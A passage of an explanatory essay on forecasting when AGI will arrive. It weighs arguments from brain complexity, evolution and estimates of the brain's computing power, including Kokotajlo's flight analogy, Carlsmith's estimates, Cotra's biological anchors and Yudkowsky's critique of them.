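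Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from DNA. He had used the figure to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain's structure is highly repetitive. One module in the cerebellum contains four types of neuron and repeats about ten billion times.

Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later interactions add information. Similarly, the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't imply that all the operating systems and games that run on it must be small.

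Myers is right about information that comes from outside. Software comes from programmers, and a child's language comes from other people, so the information in a computer or a brain isn't limited to what the chip or the genome contains. But interactions among a system's own parts don't add information in the same sense. A short program can run for years and draw an intricate pattern, yet the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity stays low, because the program and its running time together are a short description of it.

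So any complexity in a newborn's brain that the genome doesn't account for must come from somewhere else. There are three main candidates.

Engineers don't have to reproduce the enormous amount of detail that random events add to the brain as it grows. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, and both are intelligent even though their brains are wired differently.

**The mother's body.** An embryo needs a working egg cell and a womb, which supply materials and signals that its DNA doesn't contain. Nobody has a good figure for how much information they add, but it would have to be thousands of times the amount in the genome to match the detail in an adult brain.

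The most serious gap in Kurzweil's estimate is that it leaves out chemistry. DNA can be brief because it doesn't have to specify much of what cells and the laws of chemistry already do. Someone who wrote the same learning rule for a computer would have to write code for some of those processes, and the program might need far more than a million lines. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to imitate one rat neuron, which gives some idea of how much a cell does that the genome doesn't have to specify.

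nanoGPT is only 600 lines long for a similar reason. It depends on a large software library, specialised chips and a great deal of text that other people wrote. Anyone who counted only those lines would badly underestimate what it takes to build a language model. But people made the library, the chips and the text without having to explain the finished model.

Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code is therefore a guess, and Myers and Brette give good reasons not to rely on it. But their objections don't show that builders must understand an adult brain. Brette's point that the genome has no map of the brain even supports the opposite view, because it means evolution produced intelligent brains without one.

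### How long the search could take

A learning rule can be short and still be very hard to find. Guessing a random twenty-character password could take longer than the age of the universe. Turing's 1,000-unit program was also short, and he didn't expect anyone to work it out. The number of possible 25-megabyte programs has about sixty million digits, so nobody will find a good one by picking at random.

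Evolution and engineers, however, both keep what works and build on it rather than searching that way. Turing gave two reasons to expect an experimenter to be faster than evolution. Natural selection is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. Mutations are much less precise. Brette explains that they may make the whole brain bigger, for example, but they don't add a connection between two chosen neurons. The search is also easier if many different learning rules would work, because engineers need to find only one.

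Evolution took more than 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to human beings. But it had no goal of producing intelligence, and each round of selection took a generation, so engineers may need far less time. On the other hand, selection acted on vast numbers of animals at once, whereas a company may spend months and a fortune training a single large model, which limits how many designs it can try at full size. Evolution's success also isn't strong evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question, however unlikely that outcome was.

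Engineers also don't have to start from nothing, because they already have learning rules that work well for language and images. We don't yet know whether these rules can lead to general intelligence or whether something important is missing. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, which suggested that something was missing at the time. Finding a missing piece might take a year or several decades, and the size of the genome doesn't help predict which.

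Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning it. AI Impacts wanted much the same measurements from Allen, who had reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's.

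## Whether complexity is evidence that AGI is far off

People who expect AGI to take a long time often point out that the brain is intricate, that neuroscientists can't fully explain it, and that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are "almost zero evidence" that powerful AI will be hard to build.

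His essay is about "transformative AI", which usually means AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. An AGI would probably qualify, but so might a narrower system that was extremely good at research.

### Why the brain would look the same either way

Kokotajlo imagines a world in which transformative AI is easy to build. Engineers there need only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, with ten times as much training. He writes that even in that world, "my brain would still look the way it does".

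This is because the simple design would be bad for an animal. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would increase the risk of dying from predators or accidents, so it is safer to be born with some instincts than to learn everything. Evolving intricate shortcuts that save space or time also takes almost no extra resources, since animals reproduce and vary anyway. And an animal without built-in drives might be very capable but leave no descendants. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity may serve to direct people towards reproduction rather than to make them clever.

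People should expect the brain to be complicated whether or not a simple design would work, so its complexity is very weak evidence either way. This argument doesn't show that a simple design would work.

More specific facts about the brain can still matter. If neuroscientists found that the whole cortex uses a single learning rule, AI developers would have less to discover and more reason for optimism. Finding that the cortex uses hundreds of rules, all essential to reasoning, would then have to be a reason for pessimism.

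### Birds and flying machines

Kokotajlo illustrates his argument with two characters, Shorty, who thinks engineers will succeed soon, and Longs, who thinks they won't. They have the same debate twice, once about AI and once about flying machines in the late 1800s.

| | On AI | On flying machines |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty | Brains are giant neural networks, so a giant artificial network could match them. | Birds are winged creatures that push through the air, so a winged machine could fly. |
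| Longs | Brains learn by different methods, and their chemistry may matter too. | Birds flap, and the way air moves through their feathers may matter too. |
| Shorty | Size and training time are what count, and both are growing fast. | Engine power for a given weight is what counts, and it is improving fast. |
| Longs | Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why. | Birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knows how. |
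| Longs | Evolution needed billions of generations to make a human. | Evolution needed billions of generations to make a bird. |

Shorty was right about flight, even though Longs was right about the biology. People watched buzzards glide on still wings, but few realised that rising air was holding the birds up. Kokotajlo notes that there was still no complete theory of flapping flight more than a century after the first aeroplanes.

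Shorty forecasts that flying machines will arrive soon after engines produce as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. Kokotajlo tested this using data on the power and weight of historical engines, which an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected. The engines' power-to-weight ratio rose over time and matched that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flights. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which people learned to fly, and that insight and experiment determined who did it first.

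The data are rough because Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that better figures would change the overall picture. He had the idea before he had any data, which counts in its favour, although he looked up the Wright brothers' engine before commissioning the rest of the data.

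Samuel Langley's failure suggests that engines weren't the only constraint on powered flight. In December 1903, nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight, his Aerodrome crashed into the Potomac River for the second time. Its engine was about four times as powerful as theirs for a similar weight, but its design was poor. But two teams made serious attempts in the same month, which fits the claim that engines determined the decade in which powered flight was achieved.

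Kokotajlo accepts that more power won't make every design work. He writes that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. But he claims that extra power makes a working design easier to find, because cruder designs become good enough. He expects larger networks and longer training to help AI researchers in the same way. For AI, Shorty's threshold is the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain performs while growing up. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight only weak evidence that this threshold matters.

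### Naming what is missing

Kokotajlo also says that to repair the complexity argument, its defender has to name a particular property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training.

AGI may not need a feature of the brain that AI lacks, or the feature may not take long to develop. Aeroplanes never needed to flap, soar, take off from rough ground or use as little energy as birds. They did need steering, but engineers solved that problem quickly. AI researchers might also develop a missing feature quickly, because they can search through designs by computer, use larger networks that make the problem easier, or borrow an idea from biology.

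A list of things that brains have and AI lacks is weak evidence that AGI is far off. We will probably still be able to write such a list when AGI arrives, just as birds can still do things that airliners can't.

People need far fewer examples than artificial networks to learn most things. Kokotajlo argues that this alone doesn't show that powerful AI is far off, though some conclude that it does. He draws an analogy with aeroplanes, which work fine even though a bird that used as much energy would probably soon die.

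A better version, which draws on an argument by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, begins with the reason AI would need to learn from little data. Companies have plenty of data on call-centre work and truck driving. They have much less on managing a corporation, leading an army or designing a new chip. An AI that learned slowly in one of these jobs would make many serious mistakes, and the job might have changed by the time the AI had learned enough.

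The argument then has to show that a solution isn't close:

- Researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn as efficiently as people do.
- Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, even networks hundreds or thousands of times larger will need more data than people.
- Searching for a better design by computer might take too long, considering how long evolution took.
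- Efficient learning doesn't obviously require a network the size of a brain, so failure with small networks is a bad sign for large ones.

Kokotajlo considered this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up its factual claims to show what a persuasive case would look like, and suspected some were false. He also thought someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that nobody would soon learn to control them.

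Later progress has weakened the argument. In late 2021, the program EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of experience with each, and in the median game it scored slightly above human testers. This counts against the view that decades of research had led nowhere, though a video game is much simpler than a corporation.

Language models still need enormous amounts of data. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), tens of thousands of times as much language as a person encounters while growing up. After that training, however, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games and no instructions, suggest that some models can now also learn quickly by trial and error.

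Long-term memory may be a better choice of X. Hendrycks and colleagues include it in their definition of AGI, so under that definition it is necessary. The argument then depends entirely on how soon engineers will provide it. They hadn't by 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero on it, but one score isn't enough to tell whether progress has stalled.

### How far the evidence moves a forecast

A likelihood ratio shows why a missing necessary property matters so much more than complexity. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who learns of the observation should multiply the odds of the claim by this ratio:

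$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that AGI will arrive by a certain date. If the brain would almost certainly be complex whether or not AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio for "the brain is complex" might be 0.99. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2.97 to 7, which lowers the forecast from 30% to 29.8%.

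Now suppose the forecaster learns that X is necessary and that progress on it has stalled. If this evidence is four times as probable when AGI is far off as when it is near, the ratio is 1/4. The odds become 0.75 to 7, and the forecast falls to about 10%.

Complexity could change the forecast greatly only if evolution would often have produced a simple brain when a simple design was enough. If it would have done so half the time, the ratio would be about 1/2 and the forecast would fall to 18%. The dangers of large heads and long childhoods make this hard to believe.

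More examples of complexity add little evidence. Twenty independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.99, would together lower a 30% forecast to 26%. The actual change should be smaller because the observations aren't independent. The same evolutionary pressures explain both the intricate cells and the intricate wiring. A forecaster who already took the brain's complexity into account in the original 30% shouldn't count it again when someone mentions it.

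Forecasters can learn more from other observations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name trends in computing power, investment, and the regular improvement of AI systems with scale. They add that forecasters with long timelines would have to revise their assumptions if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own.

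### Problems with the analogy

Nuclear fusion suggests the opposite lesson to flight. No power station yet sells electricity from fusion, even though the sun shows that sustained fusion is possible. An optimist in the 1950s could have said that only temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas mattered, and that stronger magnets would solve any remaining problems.

Shorty could reply that he predicts success only after the key variables reach a threshold, and no reactor designed to generate power has kept its fuel hot and dense enough for long enough. But fusion researchers kept discovering new ways for heat to escape, so early optimists underestimated how hard it would be to reach the threshold. AI forecasters could make the same mistake, particularly since nobody knows how much computation AGI requires.

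People can also choose an analogy to suit their conclusion. An optimist might cite solar panels, which convert a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than most leaves. A pessimist might cite dialysis machines, which still do only part of a kidney's job some eighty years after doctors first used them. A fair test would list attempts to match biological abilities before checking which had succeeded. Kokotajlo wanted a more thorough study of such cases, and thought it would be strong evidence for short timelines if flight proved typical.

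Kokotajlo also made an engineering mistake. To show that powerful engines make clever design less necessary, he described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and assumed that its low centre of gravity would keep it upright. It wouldn't, because the rotors tilt with the craft and their thrust doesn't push it back to level. He later called the mistake embarrassing but stood by his overall argument.

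The mistake matters because it concerns his claim that power can replace insight. Modern drones fly with powerful motors and very simple bodies, much as he imagined, but they stay level because a computer constantly adjusts the rotors using sensor readings. More power made the body easier to design, but engineers still had to work out how to control it.

These objections apply to the forecast that AGI will follow soon after networks reach a certain size. They don't make the brain's complexity stronger evidence that AGI is far off, because that part of Kokotajlo's argument depends on how evolution works rather than on the history of aeroplanes.

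Another objection is that flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence evolved only once. This may mean that such intelligence is much harder to produce than flight.

### Evolution's long search

The time evolution took to produce intelligence could be evidence that AGI is far off, because an easy design should have appeared sooner. The brain's intricacy may not be, since a brain would probably look intricate whether intelligence was easy or hard to produce.

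One reason for caution is that natural selection rarely favours intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, it may die before its ability to learn helps it much. Much selection also acts on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites.

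Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the search. They started with the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects, gave each as many neurons as a fruit fly, and added other animals to reach 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need:

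$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{37} \text{ operations per second}$$

For cruder and more detailed models, Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, although the low end seems to be nearer 10<sup>34</sup> by their own figures. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

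Nobody will get AGI by simulating evolution, then, unless the computation required can be reduced enormously. But AI companies mostly use backpropagation, which doesn't depend on random changes as evolution does. The estimate is a rough upper limit on the computation needed for one method, and we can learn little from it about the others.

A deeper problem is that people can only observe a case in which evolution succeeded in producing human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which such intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In either universe, observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet.

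Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings. The fact that humans evolved then favours neither universe. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist, which makes easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as probable in this example. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists.

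Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell how difficult each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take from 0.01 to 100 hours each on average, and others hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, the hardest locks all take about the same time. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about a quarter of an hour, because any attempt in which it took much longer would have failed. Similarly, a step in human evolution that took 100 million years could normally take far longer than the Earth will exist.

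The physicist Brandon Carter used similar reasoning to argue that intelligence is probably rare. Intelligence took about 4 billion of the 5.5 billion years for which the Earth can support life. The time it usually takes to evolve should have nothing to do with the lifetime of a star, so the two are unlikely to be close. Carter thought that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans would probably have appeared earlier, so it more likely takes far longer than most planets have.

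But the same model limits the number of very improbable, or "hard", steps. On planets where intelligence evolves, the habitable time left afterwards is usually about as long as the gap between hard steps. The Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, which suggests a handful of hard steps rather than hundreds. The model also makes it likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. These results assume that the steps had to happen in order and that each had a constant chance of happening.

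Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on human success, since people could have evolved even if octopuses had stayed simple. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Birds also evolved complex brains separately, according to NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025). Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

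In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible explanations for intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. Or intelligence like that of these animals may evolve easily, while the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human is hard. Or their common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but this doesn't show which is right. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so, as humans may have done by taking over the role of dominant tool-user and causing mass extinctions.

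Even if the last step was hard for evolution, it may not be the hardest for engineers. Language and mathematics appeared very late in evolution, but computers could write fluent essays and solve difficult equations before any robot could fly through a forest and build a nest as well as a crow.

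## Estimating the computing power of a brain

Forecasters have to reduce the very complicated human brain to a single number to turn the lifetime anchor, Kokotajlo's threshold for AI, into a date. They usually count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second.

Both sides can use an estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain's complexity is a good reason to expect AGI late if matching a brain takes a million times more computing than anyone can afford. But if it takes less than companies already use, people who expect AGI late need another reason.

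### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, made the estimate in four steps:

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
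2. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes ten million reports per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

This works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons. Matching the brain's abilities this way may take much less computing than simulating its neurons.

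The fourth step is the weakest, because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. The result also depends on whether one compares the retina and brain by number of neurons or by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In the 1970s, he had compared switching in brains and circuits and got only 10<sup>12</sup>.

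Moravec believed that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive, so he used each estimate of the brain's computing power to predict a date. In 1974, he thought a project the size of the Apollo programme could build a large enough computer in about ten years. When no such project appeared, he estimated when ordinary researchers could afford such a computer. In the late 1990s, he expected a $1,000 computer to be powerful enough by about 2030.

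His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. People still disagree about whether AGI mostly requires more computing power or new ideas.

### Carlsmith's range

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

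- **Mechanistic:** add up the computing it takes to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to do what the brain does.
- **Functional:** take a part of the brain that AI can already imitate and scale up, as Moravec did.
- **Limit:** use the brain's energy supply to calculate the most computing that physics would allow it.
- **Communication:** estimate how much information the brain's parts can send to one another.

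He relied most on the mechanistic method. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and on average a signal reaches each one somewhere between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives:

$$(10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

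The most disputed part of the estimate is how many FLOPs to allow for each signal. One is enough if a synapse simply multiplies the signal by its strength. If the details of the cell matter, the true figure could be far above 100. Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer imitation of a single neuron is one reason to think those details might matter.

For the limit method, Carlsmith used Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument airtight, but he gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

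He thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. This figure is in the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. Some of the experts found figures in that range reasonable, and he thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones. But he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

He also found that experts disagreed about the burden of proof. Some started with simple models of neurons and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started with all the brain's known chemistry and wanted evidence that a model could leave any of it out. Neuroscientists can rarely provide either kind of evidence, so the answer depends largely on the starting point. People who make the complexity argument usually take the second approach without defending it.

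Even perfect data might not settle how much computing power a brain has. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processed information.

An AI chip that did about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s cost around $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale two years later, does about 10<sup>15</sup> at low precision. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a single H100 has enough raw speed to match a brain, but it would also need enough memory, a way to move data quickly and, above all, the right software.

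### From running a mind to training one

AI developers mostly create software by training it, which takes far more computing than running it afterward. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network took about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label one picture but about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. Forecasting AGI therefore also requires an estimate of the computing needed for training.

The lifetime anchor provides the simplest one. A person takes roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and become an expert at something. At Carlsmith's best guess, the brain's computation over that time is:

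$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

His full range gives 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The calculation also leaves out what evolution contributed to a newborn's brain. If Zador is right that people inherit much of what AI researchers expect a machine to learn, a machine may need more training than a child does.

Ajeya Cotra used this anchor and five others in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. According to a summary by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, her framework treats computing power as the main obstacle to progress in AI. She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% of the total for the possibility that all six are too low.

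| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computing as a human upbringing. | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes. | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The network waits longer for feedback. | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The network may wait years for feedback. | 15% |
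| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computing as all animal brains have done during evolution. | 10% |

Human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, so Cotra raised the lifetime anchor well above 10<sup>24</sup>, to a median of about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Her median for the evolution anchor was about 10<sup>41</sup>. She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend and how quickly better methods would reduce the computing required. *Biological Anchors* combined these estimates to give a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

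So under the anchors, a more complex brain means that AGI arrives later. If AGI needs ten times as much computing, the delay is the time companies take to increase their effective computing tenfold. That takes about two years if effective computing triples every year.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used estimates of the brain's computing power to support a pessimistic forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person would cost, so an AGI that was better than people at everything but more expensive wouldn't count. They listed ten events that would all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

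| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| They greatly expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
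| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%.

The complexity of neurons matters most for the third event. According to one critic's reading of their paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed one million to ten million FLOP each time a signal crosses a synapse, while Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. At 10<sup>14</sup> signals per second, the higher estimate would put a brain's computing power at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. An AGI would then cost far more than a human worker, unless engineers found a method that needed much less computation than the brain's.

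But the neuron estimate explains only part of their pessimism. Even if an AGI were certain to cost less than $25 an hour, their overall probability would rise only to 2.5%. The other four technical events account for most of the remaining pessimism. A forecaster who gave each of the five technical events an 80% chance and kept their figures for the other events would get about 12%.

The critic objected that if neurons did so much useful computing, copying the abilities of the visual cortex should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many tests of perception. Sanders replied that he didn't think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that he expected the first AGIs to be expensive and uneven. The critic later acknowledged that the paper did consider algorithms better than the brain's, although it spent only two pages on them.

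The critic also questioned the 40% for fast learning, since companies can run thousands of copies of a system at once and an AI could learn to do research without mastering physical skills first. Sanders answered that self-driving systems had learned more slowly than teenagers. A program can practise millions of games of Go in simulation because the rules are simple and the winner is easy to compute, but nobody can simulate roads perfectly, and learning by crashing real cars is expensive.

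Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs are, and that they would otherwise have given the expansion of chip production much less than 46%. But it is hard to imagine the later steps properly. By the fourth event, AI can already learn almost any job quickly and work for less than $25 an hour. Companies could use millions of copies to design robots and chip factories, so 60% for robots and 46% for chip production may still be too low.

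A chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the goal. For example, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips required, and cheaper chips would make inefficient algorithms affordable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it matters more whether AI will automate research and development, which he expects would bring AGI much sooner. He calls their definition "relatively extreme". A machine could match a well-educated adult on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities without a robot body, and however expensive it was.

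### An objection to every biological estimate

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that optimists and pessimists alike should stop basing dates on biology. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case through an imaginary conversation with Moravec and other forecasters. He says the date of AGI depends on three things:

1. how much computing people have
2. how much they know about building minds
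3. how much computing they need at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but nobody knows how to plot the other two. The amount of computing evolution needed is a poor guide to the third, because evolution produced brains by completely different methods.

He points to Moravec's 1988 prediction that by about 2010 supercomputers would do ten trillion operations per second, which was Moravec's estimate at the time of a brain's computing power. As Moravec later noted, several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, but human-level AI didn't arrive then or by 2010.

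Yudkowsky also compares computing with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's computing power is just as bad, and only looks better because people know so little about how a brain uses computing power or how an AGI would. The same objection applies to anyone who adds up the computing done by evolution and concludes that AGI must be far off.

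He is confident that a machine could match a human mind with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one that does the same total work, but the reverse isn't true.

The comparison with energy goes too far. Engineers could supply 20 watts long before they had a useful computer, so a lack of energy never held AI back. Computing has been a constraint, and AI has improved fairly predictably as companies used more of it. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* also defends the method as useful for setting rough limits on the date, even if it can't identify the year.

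However, the error in Cotra's forecast supports Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with what happened. She did well on spending and the price of computing, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. She had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent the least time on this part.

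Her assumptions implied that effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the first rate multiplies effective computing by about 2,000 and the second by about 1.5 million. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, its central date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

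According to the essay, Yudkowsky isn't fully vindicated, because he expected an entirely new approach to make the calculations useless and none had appeared by 2026. The revised date of 2030 isn't a success for the method yet either, because it still depends on the anchors, which nobody can check until AGI arrives.

### Beyond the lifetime anchor

AI developers passed the plain lifetime anchor of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP years ago. Google's language model PaLM (2022) had 540 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 780 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per number per token:

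$$6 \times (5.4 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The largest training estimate that Epoch AI had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Newer models may well have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure. Whether Grok 4 had more computing than a human upbringing depends on how much a brain does:

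| Assumed computing power of a brain | Computation in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds | Grok 4's training compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s (Carlsmith's low figure) | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (his best guess) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 500 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (his high figure) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5 times as much |
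| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (a million FLOP per signal) | 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | one 200th as much |

It was also only about a twentieth of Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor.

PaLM could explain jokes and solve some school mathematics problems, but it was nowhere near AGI. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a brain's lifetime of computing was not enough to produce AGI with the methods of 2022. That counts against anyone who expected AGI as soon as that much computing was available, but Shorty only predicted that success would come soon after. He can point out that four years later OpenAI released a model that some people call AGI, while Longs can reply that it doesn't meet the stricter definitions.

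The newest systems can do much longer tasks than PaLM's generation could. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate would be too low for an employee doing them.

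Progress on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, was even faster. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under standard conditions in September. Computing for training has grown three- or fourfold a year, so it is unlikely to explain most of a hundredfold rise in six months. It also doesn't explain why Astra scored even higher when it could keep its reasoning between moves. The lifetime anchor counts only the computing used in training, so it misses these other sources of progress.

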